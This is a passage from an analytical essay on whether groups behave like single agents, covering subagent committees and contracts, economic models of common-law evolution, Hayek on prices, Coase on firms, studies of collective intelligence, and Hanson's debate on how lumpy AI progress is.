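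There are also reasonable groups that violate the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's formula gives no value to a fair chance. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally sick patients, and gives their interests equal weight. By Harsanyi's formula, tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the kidney to the first patient. Many people would rather toss the coin. A hospital with that preference violates independence, but it is hard to see what it has wasted. A defender could say that being treated fairly is part of the outcome and should have its own utility. This works, but it moves towards the case of Shah's twitching robot, which counts as maximizing utility only because its utility function can include anything.

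### The committee with two vetoes

In the money pump, the council lost because a majority could outvote the third member each time. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, considers a committee that changes its choice only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni on their pizza and the other wants mushrooms. If the committee has a plain pizza, it will accept either topping. Once the pizza has one of the toppings, the member who wanted it vetoes a switch to the other.

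This committee has incomplete preferences because it neither ranks the two toppings nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would switch toppings for a penny, but this committee would refuse. It also can't be money-pumped. Every change it accepts makes at least one member better off and nobody worse off, so no series of changes can lead back to the starting point at a loss.

Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles could be represented by such a committee, at least if the number of options is finite. His main real example was a financial market. If a cautious trader and a bold one start with equal wealth and a boom makes the bold one much richer, the market as a whole will buy riskier assets than before, even after prices return to their old level. Its choices depend on who holds the money, so no utility function based only on its total holdings can describe them.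 If Wentworth was right, a group can avoid exploitation without becoming one maximiser.

### Why the members might sign a contract

Soares later persuaded Wentworth that this was a mistake. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes can gain by agreeing in advance to act as one agent. They use themselves, John and David, as the example. The table's last column adds their utilities with equal weights.

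| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If John and David have mushroom, John vetoes a switch to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a switch to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

A simplified version with a single offer shows what they could gain. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree beforehand not to use them, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5, and John's from 1.5 to 2. The committee with vetoes never loses money, but it misses a gain that both members want.

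The simple contract doesn't always work. If the offer of pepperoni is three times as likely as the offer of anchovy, David has to yield too often, and his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract partly random. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, his average rises to 2.75, while John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

When both have given up their vetoes, the pair ranks the pizzas by the sums in the table, so it acts as a group maximiser would under Harsanyi's theorem. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group has an incentive to keep making such contracts until it behaves like a single maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument and hope someone else will make it rigorous.

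### What the contract needs

The argument assumes that David and John have the same beliefs about which offers they will get. Suppose instead that each thinks there is an 80% chance that he will have to give way. David would then want John to give up his veto more than twice as often as David does, and John would want the reverse, so no contract of this kind could satisfy both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, and here they probably would, because each man would be glad to sign a contract that paid whoever gave way. But such a contract requires money or something else that both value.

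It also matters whether the members can bind themselves to a contract. Once they have mushroom, John will still prefer to veto a switch to anchovy. People have courts and reputations to hold them to their promises, and a designer could build a promise into software. Without some such means of enforcement, both members may break a contract they wanted to sign. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their model is odd in a related way, because its members think about the future when they sign but ignore it when they trade. They reply that this fits cases where a designer or evolution shapes the preferences in advance. Members who always looked ahead would need a contract that could adjust to new information.

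Even members who can bind themselves may fail to agree on terms. Several contracts would benefit both David and John, and each man prefers the ones in which the other gives way more often. Wentworth and Lorell allow that bargaining could break down. Bargaining is harder if the members can hide what they want, since David could pretend to hate pepperoni to get a better deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller don't know each other's valuations, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain. Greater intelligence does not remove this difficulty, because a clever negotiator may also be better at hiding what he wants. Software that others can inspect might handle this problem better than people do.

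A more basic doubt is that some of Drexler's services may have nothing to gain from a contract. Drexler notes that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another agent's purpose. A program that criticises building plans and keeps nothing from one plan to the next may not benefit from an agreement the way John does, since he will eat the pizza. The argument for contracts therefore applies best to groups whose members already have their own goals.

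Wentworth and Lorell treat real markets as a test case. Most economists say these markets do not behave like a single maximiser. But if traders are missing gains that all of them want, someone should be able to arrange the contracts and take a share of the profit, so Wentworth and Lorell ask economists why they haven't become rich this way. The cost of finding the traders and of writing and enforcing the contracts may be enough to explain why. If so, a group can remain divided for a long time even though its members would benefit from uniting if it were free to do so.

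### Choosing a plan at the start

A single agent can also have gaps in its preferences. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo, and still couldn't if the Lisbon job paid €500 less. She might swap the original Lisbon offer for Oslo, and then Oslo for the worse Lisbon offer. She would end up €500 poorer without acting against any of her preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule that prevents this. The agent looks ahead, compares whole plans and never follows one that is worse than another it could have chosen. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids foreseeable losses without having to fill the gaps in its preferences.

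Wentworth objected in a comment that the rule only moves the decision to the start, because once the woman has chosen a plan, she will behave like someone who preferred one city all along. Petersen replied that both cities were acceptable before she chose, and nothing in her preferences determined which she would pick. Petersen also proves that some choices stay open when the agent meets options it had not imagined. For example, if she can rank all the jobs within each city but never across the two, new offers will not force her to rank the best job in Lisbon against the best in Oslo.

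The two largely agree about what she will do but disagree about how to describe it. We can treat her preferences as complete if we want to predict her behaviour after she has chosen, but not if we want to know whether she could as easily have chosen otherwise.

### What would settle it

Economists have shown that if the members of a group share their beliefs, can randomise and can bind themselves at the outset to a plan for every situation, then any plan that leaves no room for mutual gain maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Nobody has an equally general result for groups whose members have private information, hold different beliefs and might break their promises. It would be useful to prove how much such a group loses by staying divided, and whether the loss shrinks or grows as its members become more capable. If the loss grew, competition would favour groups that had merged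 their goals, but if it became negligible, groups of highly capable members could stay divided indefinitely.

Researchers could test the claim more directly by building teams of AI systems with conflicting goals, giving them many trades like David and John's, and varying whether their contracts are binding. They would have to say beforehand which outcomes count, because otherwise, as Shah argues, some utility function will always fit. They could then estimate each member's weight from half of the team's choices and use those weights to predict the other half. If a team performed as well as the best single systems on a wide range of hard tasks, and no fixed weights predicted its choices, that would show that a competent system does not have to behave like a single maximiser.

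## Law as a process that improves without a single author

Legal systems are teams whose members have conflicting goals, and some have run for centuries. In common law countries such as England and the United States, judges make many of the rules about contracts, property and accidents as they decide disputes. No single person planned how those rules would fit together. Some economists have argued that the rules improve over time even if the judges are not trying to improve them. If they are right, law is a composed process that can produce better results than its members' own judgement would.

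### How a dispute becomes a rule

Suppose a train kills cows that have wandered onto the track, and their owner sues the railway. His lawyer argues that railways should fence their lines, and the railway's lawyer argues that farmers should keep their cattle in. The judge chooses between these arguments and explains why. If an appeal court agrees, its ruling becomes a precedent that the courts below it must follow in similar cases. If the rule works badly, more cows die, more farmers sue, and a later court may change it. The common law is therefore a generate-and-select loop, in which lawyers propose candidate rules, judges select among them, and the results affect which disputes come next.

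The lawyers don't have to look for the best rule. *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI* (Boer and Sileno, 2018) describes experiments in which people used evidence selectively when arguing for a claim, but were good at refuting weak arguments when arguing against it. A court can use this to reach the truth in general, even though each side only wants to win.

Law can have many authors, but something has to settle conflicts between their rules. In *Adjudication as a Private Good*, Landes and Posner (1978) think that private judges competing for customers could settle disputes well, because both sides would have to agree on the judge and would not agree on a biased one. But these judges would be bad at making rules. A judge known for making airlines pay for damage from sonic booms would never hear a sonic-boom case, because no airline would agree to appear before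 him. People would also face many conflicting precedents, with no way to tell which one would apply to them. Landes and Posner conclude that a legal system needs a single source of precedents, such as a supreme court that can reverse the other judges.

### Why costly rules return to court

Economists call a legal rule efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Suppose an unfenced railway line costs farmers €50,000 a year in dead cattle, and a fence would cost the railway €20,000 a year. The efficient rule makes the railway pay for dead cattle, because the railway will then build the fence.

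In 1973 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the common law tends towards efficient rules, largely because judges favour them. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest tried to explain the same tendency without relying on what judges want. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) reviews their models and the criticisms of them. The models start from the fact that people settle most disputes out of court, so only the disputes they don't settle can change the law.

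In Rubin's model, both sides expect to have similar disputes in future. If the railway isn't liable for the damage, making it liable would save the farmers €50,000 a year and cost the railway only €20,000. The farmers have more to gain from a new rule than the railway has to lose, so they keep going to court. Once the railway is liable, it would gain only €20,000 a year by reversing the rule, while the farmers would lose €50,000, so the farmers will offer the railway more to settle than it could expect to gain by fighting. The model assumes that the two sides can't agree on a fence, perhaps because the line crosses hundreds of farms.

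Priest's model works even if neither side cares about future cases. People go to trial when both sides are optimistic and enough money is at stake. Suppose the farmer thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, the railway thinks he has a 50% chance, and a trial would cost them €5,000 in total. If the claim is for €10,000, the 20-point gap between their estimates is worth €2,000, which is less than the cost of a trial, so they do better to settle. If the claim is for €50,000, the gap is worth €10,000 and they go to trial. Bad rules lead to more accidents and more damage per accident, so they produce more of the large claims that reach court.

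### Judges who toss coins

A simple version of Priest's model shows how little the judges need to contribute. Suppose a bad rule goes to court in 30% of years and a good rule in 10%. Whenever a rule goes to court, the judge tosses a coin to decide whether the good or the bad rule will apply from then on. A bad rule then has a 15% chance each year of becoming good, and a good rule has a 5% chance of becoming bad. In the long run, the good rule holds for this share of the time:

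$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.05}=75\%$$

The same arithmetic applies to a country with a hundred separate rules, all of them bad at first. In the first year, 30 go to court and about 15 improve. After ten years, about 67 are good. Once 75 are good, an average of 7.5 good rules and 7.5 bad ones go to court each year, and the coin flips make as many rules worse as better, on average. Someone who read only the judgments would see no sign of skill, because the improvement comes entirely from which rules people challenge.

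In terms of odds, if judges choose the good rule in a share $a$ of cases, and bad and good rules go to court at rates $b$ and $g$, the long-run odds that a rule is good are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{b}{g}$$

So litigation acts like the tester in a generate-and-select loop. Here it multiplies the odds by three.

| Share of rulings that choose the good rule | Good rules in the long run if all rules go to court equally often | Good rules in the long run if bad ones go three times as often |
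|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% |

The model never reaches a state in which every rule is good. Rubin reports that Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which good and bad rules always coexist.

### How the loop can make law worse

Unlike the coin, real judges follow precedent. If they kept the existing rule nine times out of ten, whether it was good or bad, precedent would only slow the process down. The long-run share of good rules would still be 75%, but the law would take about 17 years instead of 3 to get halfway to that share.

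Landes and Posner object that every decision that follows a rule makes it harder to overturn, so if bad rules go to court more often, they also become entrenched faster. Landes and Posner score each area of law from 0 to 1 for how far its precedents favour the efficient rule. In their illustration, the worse half of the areas starts with an average of 0.25 and the better half with 0.75. After more litigation, the averages are 0.125 and 0.80, so the overall average has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.46. They chose these numbers to show the effect and did not measure it in real courts. The result also depends on judges continuing to follow a rule however much harm it does.

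Landes and Posner also think Rubin exaggerates how much one case can change. Suppose a ruling for the farmers would reduce the two sides' combined future costs by €30,000, and a ruling against them would increase those costs by the same amount. If earlier cases give the farmers a 70% chance of winning, a trial is worth an average of €12,000 to the two sides together, before legal fees. If the chance is only 30%, a trial would cost the two sides together an average of €12,000, so they settle. In this account, bad rules survive because nobody challenges them in court. Bad rules do less damage where people can avoid them by writing a contract, so Landes and Posner expect contract law to be better than accident law.

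In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that parties who are often in court have an advantage over those who may sue only once, because they can choose which cases to fight. A railway, for example, can settle with a farmer who has a strong case and go to trial against one whose case is weak because he left his gate open. Suppose it settles so often that a bad rule in its favour reaches court in only 5% of years, while a good rule still gets there in 10%. Even if judges decided by a fair coin toss, the good rule would then hold only a third of the time. Rubin credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with the point that law can come to favour whichever side finds it easiest to organise and pay for litigation. This is a serious objection, because the same process that can improve the law can also make it worse.

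Judges may also have biases. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, imagine a judge who dislikes dogs and makes owners liable for every bite. Later, a golden retriever bites a man who kicked it. A judge who wanted an efficient rule would excuse the owners of provoked retrievers, but not of provoked pit bulls, which are so dangerous that their owners should always take care. A judge who thinks bite victims deserve what they get would excuse both, and that rule might be worse than the original. Changing a precedent takes effort, so a judge with moderate views may leave a slightly flawed rule in place while one with extreme views changes it.

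Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) are more optimistic about the average result in *The Evolution of Common Law*. Judges usually change the law by "distinguishing" a case, which means keeping the old rule but adding a factor that the earlier judge did not consider. In their model, a dog owner's liability should depend on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is. If wrongly imposing liability is as harmful as wrongly denying it, the best rule based on aggressiveness alone gets 25% of situations wrong, and adding a simple test for crowding can reduce that to 12.5%. A biased judge can misuse the new factor, even to abolish liability almost entirely. But Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the gain in precision makes such changes beneficial on average, because different judges' biases tend to cancel out. They name this result after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who wrote in 1921 that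 the eccentricities of judges balance one another. The result is weaker if most judges share a background and lean the same way.

### One rule in 461 decisions

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether a real rule became more efficient. They read all 461 decisions they could find in which American state appeal courts applied the "economic loss rule" to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. Under this rule, people who have lost only money must rely on their contracts and cannot sue for carelessness. For example, if a builder fits windows so badly that rain comes in, the owner can't sue for carelessness to recover the cost of refitting them, but she can if the rain ruins her furniture and she wants to recover that loss.

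In all but 11 cases, the person suing had a contract with the other side or could have had one, so Niblett and colleagues thought the rule was probably efficient. They looked for movement towards either a version with no exceptions or one with only the exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud. The law settled on neither. It showed some tendency to converge in the first 25 years, but in the last decade courts increasingly created exceptions that few other states accepted. Some states came to follow the rule more closely and others less. The result counted against a view that Richard Posner, one of the three researchers, had made famous.

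The result is less of a problem for the coin-toss model, which doesn't predict that states will agree. In that model, about a quarter of states have the bad rule at any time, and individual states keep switching. But the model doesn't explain why unusual exceptions became more common late in the period. Niblett and colleagues also chose a disputed area on the border between contract and accident law, and they expect faster agreement on less controversial rules. In his earlier survey, Rubin had concluded that models like his own failed to explain why the common law would be efficient, though they had drawn attention to the role of litigants.

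Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. In the civil law tradition, common in continental Europe, judges have less power to make rules and rely more on codes passed by legislatures. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite studies that found more developed financial markets in common law countries. Arrunada and Andonova (2008) dispute that common law is superior and argue that both traditions supported the move to a market economy in ways that suited their circumstances.

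### Looking for the author

Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that market prices use knowledge no planner could collect, also argued that people followed and refined laws long before anyone thought of making them. On this view, judges mostly put into words the rules that people already rely on. Christainsen's *Law as a Discovery Procedure* describes the related idea that judges draw on knowledge spread among millions of people and tested over centuries. For example, medieval merchants had their own courts and customs for trade, and Landes and Posner recount how the English courts gradually took over the merchants' rules and much of the merchant courts' business.

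Hayek accepted that law that grows this way can take a wrong turn, and that legislation may then be the only practical way to correct it. Even his account therefore sometimes requires a deliberate lawmaker, so it matters whether a legislature can be one.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that talk of a legislature's intention makes no sense, calling Congress "a 'They,' not an 'It'". His argument relies on majority cycles like the council's over its three bridge designs. In such a cycle, the winner depends on the order of the votes. The members of the majority may also support it for different reasons.

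In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), the legal philosopher Richard Ekins argues that a legislature is an agent. Its members share a standing aim of making law by an agreed procedure. A bill sets out a plan that they can all read, and when they pass it, they adopt the plan as the legislature's own, whatever their private reasons. This resembles List and Pettit's account of group agents. Voting cycles don't refute Ekins's account, because a person still intends what she chooses even when her choice depends on the order in which she considers her options.

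The disagreement matters when a law is unclear. Suppose a parliament bans fires on beaches because some members want to protect the dunes and others hate the smoke. A camper then lights a gas stove, which makes no smoke but could set the grass alight. The first group's motive supports banning the stove and the second group's doesn't, as Shepsle would expect. Ekins would have the court examine the plan. If the same law requires every beach to keep buckets of sand, its purpose is probably to stop fires from spreading, and the ban probably covers the stove. But the members may have left "fires" vague because no clearer wording could win a majority. In that case, the legislature intended to ban fires and had no intention about stoves.

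Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, asks judges in *Law's Empire* (1986) to interpret the law as though a single author, the community, had written all of it to express one coherent view of justice. He compares judges to novelists who take turns writing chapters of the same book. Each has to make the next chapter fit what came before and make the whole book as good as it can be. He does not claim that the law really has one author, so a judge could follow his advice while accepting Hayek's account of where the law came from.

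Dworkin's advice makes the judge's job much harder, because a principle from a case about cattle may bear on a case about dogs. This is Fodor's problem of relevance again. Dworkin gives the full task to an imaginary judge called Hercules, who has superhuman ability and unlimited time. Real judges depend on lawyers from both sides to find the relevant cases. If law becomes coherent this way, it does so because many people each try to read it as one work.

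Courts also have to decide whether particular people, companies and machines acted intentionally. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that the law uses intent as a tool for deciding which promises count, whom to blame and who should bear a risk, and has never treated it simply as a fact about someone's mind. In one American case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said later that he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and behaviour had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Courts convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds in the ordinary sense. American statutes recognise contracts that software makes with no human reviewing them, because the decision to use the software for that purpose supplies the intent.

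Gervais and Nay would treat AI systems similarly. A court could count a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person, and still hold the people behind it responsible. If they are right about how courts use intent, a conviction shows that blaming the company serves a legal purpose, but it doesn't show that the company is an agent. Ekins's case for group agency therefore has to rest on how legislatures form and adopt plans, not on how courts talk about intentions.

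### Whether the people do the work

Like the town's chain of offices, law is weak evidence about what limited parts can do, because a generally intelligent person takes every step. The farmer works out that the railway harmed him and decides that suing is worth the trouble. His lawyer finds an old case about sheep and sees why it matters. The judge notices that a crowded playground is different from an empty forest. A legal system may therefore show that intelligence can be organised without showing that it can be built from unintelligent parts.

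The history of AI gives this objection some support. Researchers have long borrowed ideas from institutions to design systems of many interacting programs, but in 2018 Boer and Sileno could think of no practical one that had successfully combined an interesting range of abilities. Their closest example was IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz by having several question-answering methods compete, but it only answered questions. More recent systems often use language models as their parts, so their successes are weaker evidence about what simple parts can do.

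The best reply comes from the coin-toss model. It replaces the judge, who seems to have the hardest job, with a coin, and the share of good rules still rises to 75%. Replacing the coin with judges who choose the good rule 80% of the time would raise the share only from 75% to 92%. So even in an institution full of intelligent people, some of the improvement can come from how the process selects rules to reconsider. We can't infer how much intelligence a role requires from the intelligence of the people who now fill it.

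The candidates still have to come from somewhere, but the process that supplies them may not need to understand them. Reason's *Learning Curve*, a review of a book by the computer scientist John Holland, describes how a program can find a short route between cities. It starts with random routes, makes more copies of the shorter ones, and combines parts of different routes to produce the next set. The routes improve over many rounds, although none of the program's steps involves understanding geography.

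But the programmer has specified what a route is and that shorter is better. In law, people's losses and lawsuits supply something like that score, and in the coin-toss model somebody has already written both rules. Random changes to the wording of a law would mostly produce nonsense. The reply therefore shows that a process can choose well without intelligent choosers, but it explains much less about where new options come from. A court that tossed coins could have a good rule about cattle most of the time, but when aircraft first flew faster than sound, the court would have had no rule about sonic booms to choose until someone thought of one.

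## Markets, firms and science compared with a single mind

Courts change the law one dispute at a time, so a bad rule can last for decades. Markets can respond to news within hours, even though most people who respond never hear the news. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) used this fact to argue against central planning. The argument is also a reason to think that some problems are too big for any single mind.

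### What people can learn from a price

Hayek uses tin as an example. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. A few people who know about it bid up the price, which gives everyone else who uses tin a reason to use less, even if they don't know what happened. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer too, so the effect spreads through the economy.

For example, suppose the price of tin rises from €20 to €25 a kilo. Replacing each kilo with another material would cost a cannery €22 and an electronics firm €60. Neither would switch at the old price, but at the new price only the electronics firm keeps using tin. The remaining tin goes where it is hardest to replace, although nobody has compared the two businesses.

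Hayek accepts that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably find the same solution as a market. But he doubts any planner could get those facts, because many concern a particular time and place. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows of a machine that nobody is using. Officials who turn such facts into statistics have to lump together things that differ in important ways.

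He also thinks even a single mind running a small economy would need something like prices. It couldn't rethink its whole plan after every small change, so it would give each resource a number showing how important it is to the plan and work from those numbers.

This partly answers Fodor's worry that any fact may bear on any belief. Almost anything that happens in the world could affect how much tin the cannery should use, but its managers can ignore nearly all of it and watch the price of tin. The answer is only partial because the price doesn't show what to use instead, so someone still has to think of a substitute such as aluminium.

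Computers may weaken Hayek's argument, since they can send a central office far more information than the statistics he had in mind. A shipping company, for example, can track every vessel it owns. But some knowledge exists only because somebody went looking for it, and Hayek's shipper looks for half-empty ships because he earns his living by filling them. A central system would need some other way to get people or programs to look for such knowledge.

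### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why, if prices coordinate people so well, a market economy has firms, where so many people work under a manager. A worker who changes departments usually does so because someone told him to, not because a price changed. Coase called firms "islands of conscious power", a phrase he took from another economist.

He answered that using the market takes time and effort. Suppose a restaurant owner bought every dish from independent cooks. She would have to find out what each cook charged and agree terms for each order. She couldn't avoid this by signing one detailed contract for the whole year, because she doesn't know what her guests will want in June. So she hires cooks who agree to follow her instructions within certain limits, and decides the details later.

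Coase thought firms would probably not exist without uncertainty. Soares made a similar point about long tasks, which nobody can plan completely in advance. But Coase's solution is to give someone authority over other people, who keep their own knowledge and aims.

He then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra activity tends to cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes. So the firm expands until organising one more activity costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

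Suppose a furniture maker has five jobs that it could either do itself or buy from others. The table shows only the cost of coordinating the work.

| Situation | Cost of using the market, per job | Cost of organising the first to fifth job inside | Jobs done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €100 | €40, €60, €90, €130, €180 | 3 |
| An invention mainly makes contracts cheaper | €50 | €28, €42, €63, €91, €126 | 2 |
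| An invention mainly makes management cheaper | €95 | €20, €30, €45, €65, €90 | 5 |

The telephone reduces both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of using the market, but these reductions affect the firm's size in opposite directions. Coase says the telephone would tend to make firms larger because managers can direct people far away. In a footnote, he adds that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing work within the firm.

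On Coase's view, how unified a system should be depends on the cost of coordination, so the best arrangement may change with technology. The patchwork AGI hypothesis relies on shared standards that make markets cheaper to use by letting AI agents find and pay one another. An AI manager that could read every department's files would make central direction cheaper. Coase's argument doesn't establish which effect will be larger. Because it concerns only cost, it also leaves open whether either arrangement can reach general intelligence.

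### Measuring the intelligence of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single score called the general factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups also have a general factor. They put 699 people into 192 groups and gave each group tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements, followed by a harder task. The table shows their results, with the 0.28 taken from a later review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021).

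| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups of three | 152 groups of two to five |
| Variation that the first factor explains | 43% | 44% |
| Variation that the second factor explains | 18% | 20% |
| Harder task | Checkers against a computer | Architectural design |
| Correlation of the group factor with the harder task | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of members' average intelligence with the harder task | 0.18 | 0.18 |

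Across both studies, the group factor correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated at 0.26 with how well members read emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the test of reading emotions.

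The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. If each pair of $n$ tasks has the same correlation $r$, the first factor explains this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The first study used five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28, for which the formula gives 42%. Five completely unrelated tasks would give 20%, and twenty tasks with a correlation of 0.28 would give only 32%. So groups that did well on one task had a modest tendency to do well on another.

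Critics have questioned whether groups have a general intelligence of their own. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) argued that groups are clever because their members are. In its studies, members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to that reanalysis in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

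The largest analysis supports the original claim. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which explained 44% of the variation. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, followed by its members' skill. But all 22 studies were the team's own. Rowe and colleagues' review of the field found that every attempt by researchers independent of Woolley's team had partly or completely failed to reproduce the factor, while every attempt involving the team had succeeded. This is a good reason to treat the factor as unproven.

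More recent work suggests that collective intelligence may have several factors. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found that two factors fitted better than one, though they had only 29 groups. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), two of whom worked on the 2021 analysis, prefer a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

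Even a well-established factor would be weak evidence about whether groups can be more intelligent than individuals, because it compares groups only with other groups. The factor would look the same even if every group in a study did worse than its best member would have done alone. The finding about how groups work together is better evidence for composed processes because, if it holds up, groups with equally able members can perform differently depending on how those members are organised.

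### A champion against the crowd

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people joined the World Team. They had a day to vote on each move, with suggestions from four strong young players and a public forum where they could share their analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

Sceptics take games like this as evidence that adding people doesn't add depth of thought. If a plan only makes sense to someone who can see ten moves ahead, 50,000 people who can each see three moves ahead may never find it. They may also fail to recognise it when someone suggests it, in which case they will vote it down.

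But the crowd played much better than its typical member could have. Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game, and most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own. It was only one game, but it suggests that organising many weaker players made a strong one, though not as strong as the best player in the world.

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is about a board like the one in noughts and crosses, but with many dimensions. If someone marks a fixed share of the squares, even 1%, and the board has enough dimensions, the marked squares must include a complete line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. After 37 days and hundreds of comments, he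 announced that the participants had probably found one. They published it under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

The Polymath participants had advantages over the World Team. They didn't have to agree on one idea each day, and a wrong idea lost them only some time. Others could check a correct step and build on it, and it would stay correct. The chess players had to commit to one move, couldn't take it back, and often couldn't tell whether it was good until much later.

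The crowd was also unusual in including some of the best mathematicians in the world, a few of whom did much of the work. The project shows that a group can find a proof without any member having all of it in mind, but with such a crowd it doesn't show that many shallow thinkers can replace a deep one.

### Why competition doesn't make firms evolve

Markets also select among firms, since badly run ones go bankrupt. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that firms still don't evolve as animals do, and that competition couldn't design excellent firms without a designer, because firms don't inherit enough from one another.

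He relies on an equation by the geneticist George Price. If $z$ is some characteristic and $w$ is the number of offspring relative to the average, the average characteristic changes in each generation by

$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

The equation holds in this simple form only if offspring reliably inherit the characteristic. Suppose half the bakeries in a region test new recipes before selling them. Bakeries that test leave 1.2 successors on average, and the others leave 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so if successors always keep the parent firm's habit, the share of bakeries that test rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and reaches 98% after ten. But if half of the successors decide by tossing a coin instead, the share never gets above about 59%.

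Yudkowsky thinks real firms are more like the second case. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't copy themselves into each new firm. DNA is copied with around one error per hundred million letters per generation, so small advantages can accumulate over thousands of generations. Firms have had perhaps ten generations. He concludes that people design the complicated features of companies, and that bankruptcy only removes some of the worst designs.

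Firms copy one another's successful ideas without having offspring, though perhaps less often than people think. Few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control, even after decades of promotion. A rival can see a firm's product more easily than the habits that produced it.

This is a strong argument against relying on competition to produce intelligent firms. It is much weaker against Hayek, because tin prices can coordinate users who inherit nothing from anyone. It is also weaker against science and law, which keep their results in writing. A mathematician can copy a theorem exactly, and it will be just as true a thousand generations later. Yudkowsky's point about new ideas still applies to science and law, since people with general intelligence wrote the theorems.

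### Big pieces or small ones

The economist Robin Hanson has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake all the others. He thinks this depends on how "lumpy" useful abilities are. If one great insight provides most of them, whoever has it may not need anyone else. If they come from thousands of small improvements, no single mind or firm is likely to find them all, but a crowd can combine the improvements its members find. Hanson thinks innovation has rarely been lumpy enough for one small project to take over.

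*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguishes the lumpiness of progress from the lumpiness of tasks, which is what matters for Drexler's model. Even if progress comes in small steps, it may be cheaper for one system to do many jobs than to divide them among separate services. Rohin Shah, a critic whom Hanson quotes, expected a single agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks, because in computer vision and language, systems that learned a whole task at once had beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts.

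Hanson compares such critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms. Most scholars now think that firms would not become huge even without regulation. Firms do better to keep a job in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or when outside contracts are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson also thinks people exaggerate how little structure AI systems have, and he expects systems with a much wider scope to need more structure.

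The comparison is useful but depends on Coase's explanation of why firms stop growing. The person in charge of a large firm makes more mistakes partly because her attention is limited. A company that could run a thousand copies of its best manager might not have this problem, or might have it only at a much larger size. The copies would still have to spend time keeping track of one another's decisions.

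Language models are also mixed evidence. Training on text gave them broad competence all at once, which looks lumpy. But developers improved them through many changes to data, hardware and training methods, and millions of people wrote the training text.

### AI models as institutions

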